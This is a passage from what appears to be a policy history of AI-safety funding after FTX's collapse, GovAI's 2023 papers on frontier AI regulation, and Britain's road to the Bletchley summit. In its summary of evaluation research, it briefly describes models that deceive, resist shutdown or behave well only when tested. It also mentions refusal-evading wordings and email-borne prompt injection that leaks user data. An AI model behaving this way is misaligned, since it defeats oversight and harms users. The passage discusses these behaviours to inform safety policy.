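The commission had opened its inquiry in December 2022. Two of the British charity's trustees had ties to FTX's philanthropy. One was chief executive of the FTX Foundation and the other was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The commission found that these roles made it unclear whom the two were acting for, and that until October 2022 new trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts of interest. Both resigned during the inquiry. But the commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over the FTX money, and said the other trustees acted quickly to protect the charity. A separate investigation by the law firm Mintz, commissioned by Effective Ventures, found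 no evidence that anyone there knew of the fraud.

FTX's customers recovered more than people expected in 2022. The estate sold most of its Anthropic shares for $884 million, according to Longterm Wiki, so the investment that had inflated the AI total made a large profit for creditors. In October 2024 a court approved a plan to pay out as much as $16.3 billion, CoinDesk (2024) reported. Under the plan, 98% of creditors would get 118% of their claims in cash, according to CoinGape, though some would have preferred cryptocurrency.

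The Alignment Research Center had said that its grant morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors, but that it might change its mind if they were unexpectedly repaid in full. By the bankruptcy plan's measure, most of them were, which complicates the moral case for returning grants. But grantees could not have known this in November 2022, and keeping the money then would have meant risking other people's savings on a recovery.

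### One large donor again

The collapse left Open Philanthropy as the only donor of its size for this work. Jaan Tallinn and others increased their giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $21.29 million from one round in 2023, slightly above the top of its estimate. But that total covered every subject it funded, and FTX's Future Fund had awarded six times as much in about four months.

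GovAI remained dependent on Open Philanthropy. In its report for 2023, GovAI said that it wanted more donors and planned to hire a full-time fundraiser, but also that it was about to receive a new Open Philanthropy commitment that would cover most of its expenses for two years. Open Philanthropy lists four grants to GovAI between November 2024 and February 2025, totaling $4.4 million. By comparison, Tallinn gave GovAI $756,000 in 2025, most of it through a pledge to match other donations, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*.

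FTX's failure removed the Future Fund as a possible alternative to Open Philanthropy, on which these groups already depended. Open Philanthropy was GovAI's largest known donor before the Future Fund existed. A director who disagreed with Open Philanthropy in 2023, or whose application it had rejected, had nowhere else to ask for several million dollars.

It is less clear that the Future Fund would have brought more variety. Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, advised it, and its chief executive was also prominent in the movement. The fund shared many priorities with Open Philanthropy, so groups that cared mainly about discrimination or privacy would probably still have looked elsewhere for money. Regranting might have helped, because it gave more than 100 people some say over the money, but more than half of them had made no grants by June, and the trial ended with the fund.

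Newcomers probably lost more than the established institutes did. The fund had made 119 grants of less than $50,000, many to people learning a new field or changing careers. These small grants were a quick way to bring people into a field that was short of them, and a foundation that mostly gives large grants to institutes can't easily do the same.

### Did officials lose trust?

The collapse damaged effective altruism's public reputation. Kahn (2022), in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, predicted that the scandal could cut funding for AI safety and put talented students off the field. Dustin Moskovitz wrote that the movement had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's behaviour or given him a convenient excuse for it, and that both were bad. The Centre for Effective Altruism had listed losing major donors and losing its reputation as separate risks in its charity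 filings, and both happened in the same week.

Evidence that officials turned away from the think tanks is much harder to find. In January 2024 the American standards agency, NIST, admitted GovAI to a group of outside organisations advising on AI safety. American critics attacked effective altruism's influence in Washington, but mainly over Open Philanthropy's links to AI companies, which predated the scandal. GovAI did not run out of recruits either, since its fellowship doubled in size in 2023, although we can't tell from the number of places how many good candidates stayed away.

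Britain offers the best test of whether officials avoided these groups after the collapse. Throughout 2023, a public body was investigating GovAI's sponsoring charity over the charity's connections to FTX. That same year, a government department took GovAI's memos and borrowed its staff. The department that most needed GovAI's help evidently did not avoid the group, though some officials may have done so quietly, with no reason to say so in public.

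## How did so many papers on frontier AI rules appear in 2023?

While its parent charity was dealing with the FTX bankruptcy, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had what it called its most productive year. Its list of work from January 2023 to March 2024 has about 60 items, including 37 papers and reports. The list includes anything GovAI's researchers contributed to, and Google DeepMind staff led two of the best-known papers on it.

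Seven of the papers contain most of the main proposals. In May, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) asked experts what AI companies should do, and *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) explained how to test models for dangerous abilities. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argued for government rules, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) outlined new international bodies. That autumn, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023) considered when developers should stop releasing their models openly. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) set out what should happen when a model fails a safety test, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan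 and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud computing companies check who their customers are.

| 2023 | Paper | Lead institution | Authors with AI company ties | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Schuett and colleagues | GovAI | 0 of 7 | A list of 50 safety practices for companies |
| May | Shevlane and colleagues | Google DeepMind | 13 of 21 | Tests for dangerous abilities and for the tendency to use them |
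| July | Anderljung and colleagues | GovAI, with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others | 9 of 24 | Safety standards, reporting, and supervision or licences |
| July | Ho and colleagues | Google DeepMind | 5 of 11 | Four international bodies |
| September | Seger and colleagues | GovAI | 0 of 22 | Keep some models closed, at least at first |
| Autumn | Alaga and Schuett | GovAI | 0 of 2 | Joint pauses after failed tests |
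| October | Egan and Heim | Harvard Kennedy School and GovAI | 0 of 2 | Customer checks by cloud providers |

(The company column counts contractors and people who also had a post elsewhere.)

### What 51 experts agreed on

Schuett and colleagues wanted to find out which safety practices already had wide support. They wrote to 92 experts at AI companies, universities, think tanks and other organisations, and 51 of them (55.4%) answered between 26 April and 8 May 2023. The questions were about companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or outperforms people across a wide range of mental tasks.

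Respondents rated up to 50 statements about what such companies should do. On average, 85% agreed with a statement. Seven statements won the agreement of 98%, which means everyone but one person. They said that companies should:

- assess the risks of a powerful model before releasing it
- test models for dangerous capabilities
- commission outside audits of their models
- hire outside red teams to attack their models
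- restrict who can use a powerful model and how
- monitor models after release
- check research for possible harms before publishing it

Only one statement failed to win a majority. It said that companies should tell one another before releasing a powerful model, and 42% agreed.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks. Respondents rated about 45 statements each, and the median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per statement. The statements were also abstract, as Schuett and colleagues pointed out. Respondents could easily support outside audits without agreeing on who picks the auditor or what happens if the model fails.

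GovAI's researchers chose experts for the survey mainly for their record in AGI safety and governance, and admitted that they had probably favoured people they knew. They did not try to include safety engineers, people from aviation or nuclear power, or scholars who study how technologies and organisations work. Of the 33 respondents who let GovAI name them, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and two at Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest funder. None of the 33 came from AI Now, DAIR or the Ada Lovelace Institute, although the other 18 respondents stayed anonymous. A company could still use the survey's 50 statements as a checklist, but an official should have read the percentages of agreement as the opinion of one professional circle.

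### Could it, and would it?

Risk assessment and testing for dangerous capabilities had the most support of the practices in the survey. Shevlane and colleagues explained what such tests would involve, focusing on extreme risks like tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Developers don't fully know what a general-purpose model can do until they have trained it, so someone has to test it.

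"Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" proposed two kinds of test. A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something dangerous. The paper lists nine such abilities, including breaking into computer systems, deceiving people, helping to build weapons and spreading to other computers without permission. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model would tend to use its abilities harmfully, for example by pursuing goals that nobody gave it or resisting attempts to shut it down.

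The distinction is useful because a malicious user can supply the intention that a model lacks. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggested that developers treat as highly dangerous any model whose abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if someone misused it or if it had harmful aims of its own. To release such a model, a developer would need very strong controls on users and very good evidence about how it behaves.

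A company that followed their plan would start testing before it trained a large model, using smaller ones to forecast what the large one might do. It would repeat the tests during training. If the results were worrying, it could pause, change its methods or settle for a smaller model. Outside researchers and auditors would examine the finished model, and the company would release it gradually. Testing would continue after release, because users find abilities that developers missed.

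Before OpenAI and Anthropic widely released GPT-4 and Claude, the Alignment Research Center had already tested whether the models could spread by themselves. Google DeepMind was already using a game called "Make-me-say" to test models for manipulation. In the game, a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

Alignment is much harder to test than ability. A model's statement that it doesn't mind being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent it. A model that can detect tests could also behave well only during them. And if developers train models to pass, the tests stop measuring safety. Shevlane and colleagues compared this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars polluted far less in emissions tests than on the road. They said testing was necessary but not sufficient.

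### The case for regulation

A company can run every test on the list, get an alarming result and still release the model. Anderljung and colleagues argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough for frontier models. They defined these as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. They used "could" because some of the rules would have to apply before anyone knew what a model was capable of.

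"Frontier AI Regulation" based its case for rules on three problems. The first is that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Models improve fairly smoothly overall as developers use more compute, but particular skills, such as arithmetic or answering questions in Persian, have seemed to arrive suddenly, though researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. A model can also improve after release. Users found that they could get much better answers from existing models by asking them to reason step by step, so a test before that discovery would have understated what the models could do.

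Misuse is also hard to prevent once a model is on the market. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can even hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant send out its user's private data when it reads the message. Banning the underlying skill is rarely an option, because the same skill lets a model write company newsletters and propaganda.

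Finally, models can spread beyond their developers' control. In 2023 the most advanced ones cost tens of millions of dollars to train but far less to use, so many more people could afford to misuse one than to build one. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted it on several websites. Thieves can also take a model before its developer releases it, and a regulator who checks models only at release would then be too late.

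Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to begin by getting companies, academics, consumer representatives and experts on ethics and safety to write standards together. Regulators would also need information, which they could get through compulsory reports, audits and legal protection for whistleblowers. The proposed first standards resemble the survey's favourites: assess the risks, bring in outside experts, let the results decide how to release the model, and keep watching it afterwards. The paper gives examples of how a developer might act on what it finds:

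| Result of the risk assessment | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer primary-school biology questions | Release it with no extra limits under these rules |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific papers as well as a person but has no new ideas | Monitor it carefully, for perhaps 12 months |
| Severe risk from some uses | An assistant that can help design vaccines but also predict which germs would evade them | Check users' identities, ban some uses and monitor the rest |
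| Severe risk that safeguards can't contain | An assistant that can design a new pandemic germ and order its manufacture | Withhold it, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

To make companies comply, governments could start with voluntary certificates, or give a regulator the power to name offenders, fine them and keep them off the market. The most demanding option is to require a licence to release a frontier model, or even to develop one. A release licence would work much like the approval drug companies need to sell a medicine. A development licence might require good protection against theft. The paper compares it to the special certificate that experimental aircraft need in the United States, even for test flights.

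The paper said licences were warranted only for the most dangerous activities, and only if weaker measures looked inadequate. It did not recommend them for the AI systems of 2023. It did not settle on a definition of a frontier model, but one option was to cover any general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, which was perhaps more than any developer had used by then. A company can work out in advance whether it will exceed such a threshold. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of compute, so the threshold would have to be lowered over time.

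### When should a model stay closed?

Rules on how to release a model have little effect once anyone can download it. Seger and colleagues used "open-sourcing" to mean making a model's design and weights freely available. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and someone who has them can run the model, change it and share it without asking the developer.

Like Shevlane and Dafoe in 2020, Seger and colleagues expected openness to help defenders less with very capable models than with ordinary software. Users can remove a model's safeguards or train it further to make it better at something dangerous. Flaws take a lot of time and money to study and are often hard to fix. Even if the developer fixes one, it can't take back the old version or make anybody install the new one, and criminals have good reason to keep the old one.

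The first version of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, had a safety filter that users easily switched off. The company later removed unsuitable pictures from the training data instead, so that the model would be worse at producing such images.

Seger and colleagues did not claim that any existing model was too dangerous to publish, and said openness had done much more good than harm so far. They thought that some models likely to appear in the near future should stay closed, at least until society had better defences. (One sentence of their introduction has it backwards and says the risks may become so severe that the *benefits* outweigh the costs, which suggests they were in a hurry.)

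They looked for other ways to get what people value about openness:

- Outside researchers could study a closed model through a special connection that gives them more access than ordinary customers have.
- Trusted partners could download a model after the developer had checked who they were, with a hidden mark in each copy to help trace leaks.
- A developer could release a model in stages and watch how people used it.
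- Citizens' assemblies could help decide how companies should develop and release AI.

Seger and colleagues suggested letting an independent panel with members from different groups decide who gets access, so that companies couldn't admit only friendly researchers. They thought Britain's new AI taskforce might play that role there. They also doubted that publishing a model takes as much power from large companies as supporters say. Most people still can't afford to train a leading model, and a company that gives one away can put outsiders' improvements into its own products for free.

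### Cloud customers, joint pauses and world bodies

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to make cloud companies check who was renting large amounts of compute, keep records and report risky customers. The government would set a compute threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers and adjust it as technology changed. The government had already been considering such checks for foreign customers, and Egan and Heim applied the idea to frontier AI.

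Alaga and Schuett proposed that when a model turns out to have a dangerous ability, its developer should stop some of its work and tell its rivals, who would stop similar work too. They would all resume only when they had adequate safeguards. The joint pause is meant to keep a company from falling behind because it stopped alone. But competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back a product, and participants in a workshop held for GovAI's survey had already named this as an obstacle to cooperation.

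Ho and colleagues described four possible international bodies. A commission would report on the science of advanced AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. A second body would set safety standards and might check that countries followed them. A third would bring advanced AI to poorer countries, and a fourth, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, would gather researchers to work on safety. They also acknowledged difficulties, and doubted, for example, whether it would be worth taking safety researchers away from the companies that build the models.

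### How did they write so fast?

The survey closed on 8 May 2023 and its results came out the same month. GovAI and its partners published most of this work themselves, often as white papers, which was much faster than going through journals. Large teams also helped. *Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, including lawyers, economists and computer scientists, and some of them contributed mainly by commenting on a draft at a workshop.

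More important, many of the authors had worked together for years. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe had written together at GovAI and were both now at Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, now at OpenAI, and Markus Anderljung had both worked on the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's 2021 report. *Frontier AI Regulation* had six main authors, including Leung, Anderljung, Jess Whittlestone of the same centre, and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI, who had led GovAI's work on the Windfall Clause. It shared seven co-authors with *Model evaluation for extreme risks*.

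Anderljung could also draw on his 2022 secondment to the Cabinet Office. Jonas Schuett, who co-wrote four of the seven papers, had been studying corporate risk management since before he joined GovAI's policy team.

None of the four longest papers is known to have been drafted before ChatGPT came out. The earliest trace of any of them is from February 2023, when Shevlane and colleagues held an online session to discuss theirs. That month, Leung and Anne le Roux, who left GovAI for Anthropic at about that time, helped organise a one-day workshop on testing for dangerous capabilities. Two articles by Schuett, on the EU's planned AI Act and on how to define the scope of AI laws, appeared in journals early in 2023. Journals are slow to publish, so he had probably written both before ChatGPT's release.

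The ideas in these papers were often older than the drafts. Seger and colleagues recommended access for researchers, a form of the structured access Shevlane had studied, and also mentioned the Windfall Clause. The 2023 papers mostly added detail about tests, thresholds and enforcement, which researchers could describe better now that companies were testing models like GPT-4.

CSET had a smaller part in this. Helen Toner commented on *Frontier AI Regulation*, and in October CSET published an article by Toner and Tim Fist, one of the paper's authors, on how to design such rules. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, cites the two works together as overviews of the possible requirements.

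### Should AI companies help write the rules?

*Frontier AI Regulation* had six main authors, three of whom worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which would have been among the first companies to need a licence. This can matter even when employees are honest, because people find it easier to imagine rules their employer could accept.

The survey offers weak evidence of such a pattern. Respondents from AI companies agreed with the statements more than academics and think tank staff did. But they were less supportive of telling a government before releasing a powerful model, averaging 0.5 on a scale from -2 to 2, compared with 1.5 for academics and 1.0 for think tanks and non-profits. The groups were small and this difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

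Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged the danger of regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. They suggested consulting a wide range of groups and making officials wait before taking jobs with companies they have regulated. They also noted that being listed as an author did not mean agreeing with everything in the paper. That is fair, but it means readers can't tell which authors supported licences. The companies had built the models, so they brought knowledge that few outsiders had. They didn't all want the same thing. Jack Clark of Anthropic, a co-author of *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, opposed licences.

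Anderljung and colleagues shared Deborah Raji's worry that licences would protect the leading companies from competition. They proposed covering only the most dangerous models, helping smaller developers with the cost of complying, and giving governments the power to stop abuses of market dominance. But a high compute threshold would exempt smaller developers only at first. Anderljung and colleagues expected the threshold to be lowered as methods improved, which would bring those developers under the rules just as frontier models became cheap enough for them to build.

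Limits on open-source models have a similar drawback, since they would mostly benefit companies that already sell access to closed ones. Seger and colleagues conceded that companies "might use safety concerns as an excuse" to gain an advantage, but replied that a developer can always open a closed model later and can't undo a mistaken decision to publish. This is a good reason to test models before release, but Seger and colleagues left it to others to define how much danger should be enough to keep a model closed. The question was contentious even within GovAI's circle. About 14% of the survey's respondents disagreed that companies should keep powerful models closed unless they could show that publishing them was safe enough, one of the highest levels of disagreement for any statement.

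The objection that the evidence was weak is harder to answer. *Frontier AI Regulation* said that the models then in use did not appear to have the dangerous abilities it warned about. One of its most striking examples was a drug-discovery system that generated more than 40,000 candidate poisons when researchers asked it to, but the paper's own definition of frontier AI excludes narrow systems like this one. The paper also cited GovAI's survey several times to show that experts supported its standards. At least seven of the paper's co-authors had answered that survey, so the paper was partly citing their own views.

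The authors replied that waiting for proof could mean waiting for a disaster, because a model's abilities may become clear only after thousands of people have copies. So they wanted governments to start building expertise, standards and reporting immediately, and to introduce licences only when there was evidence of large-scale danger. That order made sense in 2023, since reports and tests would produce the missing evidence. Their argument gave much weaker support for licensing anyone immediately.

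### What became of the proposals?

Companies took up testing fastest. Anthropic adopted a policy in 2023 that ties its safety measures to what its models can do. Mary Phuong, who worked on *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, went on to lead tests of Google's Gemini models for abilities such as persuasion, hacking and spreading on their own. In July 2026, *ANCHOR*, a paper on testing AI agents, called such evaluations "central" to understanding catastrophic risk. It also criticised the early ones for testing single abilities in situations that researchers had made up. *ANCHOR* instead tests whether an agent would help a malicious user produce something harmful.

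Other companies wrote safety policies too. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024*, its researchers designed a rubric for grading these policies and began working with Britain's AI Security Institute on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to release. Jide Alaga, who wrote the pausing paper with Schuett, moved to the testing group METR and then to Google DeepMind, according to GovAI's page *Jide Alaga*. The paper's scheme for joint pauses has not become standard practice.

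Governments adopted the milder proposals in *Frontier AI Regulation*. *From Principles to Rules* cites British guidance for companies, President Biden's order on AI and the EU's AI Act as sources of requirements for frontier developers, such as assessing risks. Biden's order made companies report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, a figure suggested in *Frontier AI Regulation*, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since August 2026 the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers, as The Next Web reported that month. These powers are close to those of the supervisor described in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

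None of the three measures required a licence to train or release a frontier model, or stopped developers from publishing powerful models for anyone to download. Chinese companies in particular have continued to publish them.

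## What did the British government use in 2023?

In March 2023 the British government thought it was too early to regulate models like the one behind ChatGPT. By November it had hosted an international summit on the dangers of frontier AI and was setting up a public body to test such systems. GovAI says it gave officials extensive advice during those months. Government documents show that the government wanted people from GovAI's circle. They do not show that GovAI's papers changed the government's mind.

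### From a light touch to Bletchley Park

The white paper of 29 March offered a "proportionate and pro-innovation" framework that would help make Britain an "AI superpower" (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, 2023). Existing regulators would each apply five principles, including fairness and transparency, in their own sectors. They would have no legal duty to do so at first (Seger, *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024*, 2024). The government also considered specific rules for large general-purpose models but called them premature, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy written at GovAI (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025).

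That spring the government announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce, based on its Covid vaccine taskforce. The new Taskforce's original purpose was largely to give Britain its own AI capabilities and to spread the use of reliable models. Its focus shifted to safety after Prime Minister Rishi Sunak put Ian Hogarth in charge in June. Hogarth was a technology entrepreneur who had written that "we are not powerless to slow down this race".

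About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended the summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and leading companies agreed to let governments test their next models before release. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak had announced the week before.

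Sunak still didn't want a new law. In August a House of Commons committee had asked for a tightly focused AI bill, but the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, barely mentioned AI. Britain therefore took up frontier model testing, an idea GovAI's researchers had helped to develop, but not the compulsory standards and supervision they had proposed in July.

### What GovAI says it supplied

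In its report for 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) said it had written "a number of memos" for British policymakers and lent staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It also said its survey of experts had circulated widely among British and EU policymakers. Ben Garfinkel and Lennart Heim published a post on what the summit should try to accomplish, and GovAI gave remarks at the summit.

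The memos are the hardest of these to assess, because GovAI doesn't say what they recommended or who read them. Its list of published policy advice doesn't help much, because six of the seven items are for American institutions. The only British one, whose lead author was Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is a response to a government review of computing needs.

The secondments are better evidence, since the department had to agree to take the people. It also badly needed them. In his first progress report for the newly renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), Hogarth wrote that the department had about 1,500 civil servants when he arrived in June but only one frontier AI researcher. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his PhD to join in April. Even two or three borrowed specialists could make a noticeable difference there. But GovAI doesn't say how many it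 sent, and it describes their contribution as "implementation capacity", which suggests that they helped to carry out decisions more than to make them.

GovAI's own historians, Ritchie and colleagues, claim little for it in their account of 2023. They mention its papers as part of the debate over regulating frontier AI, but not its memos or secondments. They may have been modest or discreet, but they had no reason to play down GovAI's importance.

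### Whom the Taskforce named

Hogarth named his advisers, senior recruits and partners in his progress reports, which makes the reports a useful check on whose help the government used. The first advisory board had seven members. Three were national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The others were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and Matt Clifford, an investor who was one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. None of the seven came from GovAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience or Cambridge.

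By the end of October 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce had 11 partner organisations, which Hogarth listed in his second report. They included Redwood Research, Apollo Research, the Center for AI Safety, RAND and ARC Evals, which had tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release. Others were security or data companies. GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience were not on the list.

This doesn't contradict GovAI. Hogarth was listing technical partners that could build or run tests, and GovAI's staff mostly did policy research. Its secondees worked for the department, which was much larger than the Taskforce. Still, GovAI had called itself "exceptionally well-positioned" to contribute to Britain's plans, so one would expect to find it in two reports that list so many names.

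Private donors had helped prepare some of the groups that did appear. RAND had received Open Philanthropy grants for AI work, and FTX's charity had funded the Center for AI Safety. But the Taskforce most needed engineers who could test a model within weeks, and the policy institutes had few.

The second report contains one clear link to GovAI's early work. Hogarth announced that Jade Leung, one of GovAI's first researchers, had joined from OpenAI, and he recommended her 2019 Oxford doctoral thesis to readers with "interest and energy to spare". Under the grades of evidence used here, her appointment counts as a former member of staff in a responsible post, and the recommendation comes close to an official citation. But Hogarth emphasised her work at OpenAI on frontier regulation and safety procedures, so GovAI shares the credit for helping to train her with OpenAI.

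Divya Siddarth, another co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, also joined the Taskforce, on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project. With Leung, that made two of the paper's 24 authors. They may have brought ideas with them, though neither worked for GovAI at the time.

### The paper on frontier AI risks

On 25 October the government published a discussion paper on what frontier AI could do and the risks it posed. The paper included previously classified information. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, called this an "unusual decision" and said the aim was to base the summit on evidence.

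The government's definition of frontier AI, like GovAI's, covers "highly capable" general-purpose models. But the government left out GovAI's condition about danger to public safety and required only that the models "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This let officials decide which models to discuss without first proving that any of them was dangerous.

The shared wording suggests influence, but it is unclear how the term reached the government. Staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*. The heads of both companies were talking to Sunak directly, and OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft had named their new industry body the Frontier Model Forum. A civil servant could have picked up the term from any of these sources.

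Participants at the summit also suggested testing models early in training and forecasting their abilities before training began, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Shevlane and colleagues had proposed both in May, in a paper led by Google DeepMind staff. The summary doesn't name the participants who raised these ideas, and Google DeepMind also attended the summit.

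The clearest official citation of *Frontier AI Regulation* came after 2023. GovAI reports that the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which the British government commissioned at Bletchley, cited the paper. Bengio chaired the report, and the AI Safety Institute provided its secretariat. The citation shows that the paper had become part of the literature officials relied on by 2024, but it can't explain their decisions in 2023.

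### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Cambridge

In August 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience followed its 2021 report on extreme risks with *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a guide for British policymakers that it wrote with CETaS, the security centre of the Alan Turing Institute. The Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, was a sensible partner because the government already knew it well and listed it among the hosts of discussions before the summit. Whittlestone and Nikhil Mulani also proposed on GovAI's website that developers of large models share information with the British government.

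The government did get more information from developers, but through voluntary agreements Sunak had reached with them. The centre was still pressing for faster action in 2024, when it warned that moving too slowly would leave existing harms unaddressed and let other countries set the terms of regulation.

Cambridge had two relevant centres, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the second, signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Hogarth also signed it, three months before Sunak appointed him. They evidently shared a concern, but signing the same letter doesn't show that they had ever spoken to each other.

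The Taskforce recruited David Krueger from Cambridge, but Hogarth introduced him as a member of a machine learning laboratory there, not of either centre. Krueger helped plan the research programme and returned to academia after about six months.

| Group | Contribution in 2023 | Trace in the Taskforce's reports |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Memos, secondments, a post on the summit and remarks there | Not named; early researcher Jade Leung hired from OpenAI |
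| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Guide to AI risk with the Turing Institute | Not named |
| Cambridge's two centres | Work with GovAI; one director signed the pause letter | Not named; David Krueger came from a Cambridge laboratory |
| RAND | Risk assessment | Partner |
| ARC Evals, Redwood Research, Center for AI Safety | Model testing and technical research | Partners |

### What changed Sunak's mind?

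Sunak's policy changed between the white paper on 29 March and a speech on 12 June, in which he said that leading on AI meant leading on AI safety. *Frontier AI Regulation* came out in July, so its publication cannot explain the change. GovAI's survey and the paper on model evaluation appeared in May and could have contributed, but the prime minister was listening to other people that month.

In late May Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic visited Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), they politely discussed economic opportunities until Sunak surprised them by asking about the risks and why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He also got each of them to agree to give his government access to new models before release.

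TIME puts the meeting about three weeks before the speech of 12 June, but the declaration, a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, was not published until 30 May. Either Sunak had heard about it in advance or TIME's two sources conflated the events. The official account of the meeting is better evidence that the subject came up. It said they had discussed risks from disinformation to "existential threats", a passage highlighted in *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, a post on the EA Forum. Hassabis also briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed such a threat, according to the New Statesman (2026).

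The extinction statement, signed by hundreds of scientists and executives, then made the risk harder for politicians to ignore. According to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), policymakers were "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit in June.

It is less clear whose idea the summit was. Ritchie and colleagues write that the three chief executives argued Britain could lead one, while TIME describes Sunak inviting them to an event his government was already planning. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had proposed a global AI summit in London, though it was more concerned with ethics than catastrophe.

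Sunak had his own reasons to like the idea. He had many contacts in Silicon Valley, and he wanted economic growth and an international role for Britain after it left the EU. He said he wanted the country to be the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation. Britain could hardly match American or Chinese spending on AI, but it could host a summit. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, noted in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that Sunak got Vice President Kamala Harris, the European Commission's president and Elon Musk to attend.

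Hogarth and Clifford mattered most after the decision was made. Hogarth had to persuade researchers to accept government pay, and he did it largely through personal contacts, which let him approach experts directly when a think tank could only recommend hiring them. After a trip to California, he thanked people who had told their friends to join and had used "goodwill with company leaders" for the Taskforce. He measured progress by his researchers' combined years of experience with frontier AI, which rose from 3 in June to 50 in early September and 150 by the end of October.

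The Tony Blair Institute may have had more influence than GovAI on how the government organised this work. Its *New National Purpose*, written while the Taskforce still had its original name, recommended that the Taskforce report directly to the prime minister, that the government dissolve its AI Council, and that Britain create a national laboratory to research and test safe AI. Hogarth reported to both Sunak and the technology secretary, the council held its last meeting on 21 June, and the AI Safety Institute resembles the proposed laboratory. Three matches are stronger evidence of influence than one, but officials may already have been planning some of these changes.

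### Politico and the "doomers"

On 14 September, Politico published an article by Laurie Clarke headlined *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*. With that headline, Politico accused Sunak's advisers of being preoccupied with catastrophe and of coming from technology industry circles.

The first is largely fair as a description of the Taskforce's early researchers. Hogarth said a week earlier that they had experience at Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, as well as DeepMind and Microsoft. People from these places were likely to think that advanced AI might be extremely dangerous, and few had spent their careers on discrimination or workers' rights. But the advisory board had more intelligence and security officials than AI researchers, and such officials had long worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, independently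 of Silicon Valley.

The second accusation is harder to dismiss because the companies had such direct access to Sunak. The Taskforce answered that Britain needed its own testers so that companies would not be "marking their own homework". Hogarth had made this argument before Clarke's article appeared. It is a good argument but an incomplete one, because a government that hires from the companies and depends on them for access still has to work at being independent.

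Others objected to the summit's guest list and its emphasis on hypothetical disasters, and campaigners put their complaints in an open letter. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill acknowledged the criticism but thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead. The government replied in its summary of the summit that work on frontier risks did not exclude work on existing harms. It had also hired Rumman Chowdhury in October to work on AI's effects on society. By February 2024, Chowdhury and the new institute had agreed to find "other ways of collaborating", and the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield was leading that work.

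### From safety to security

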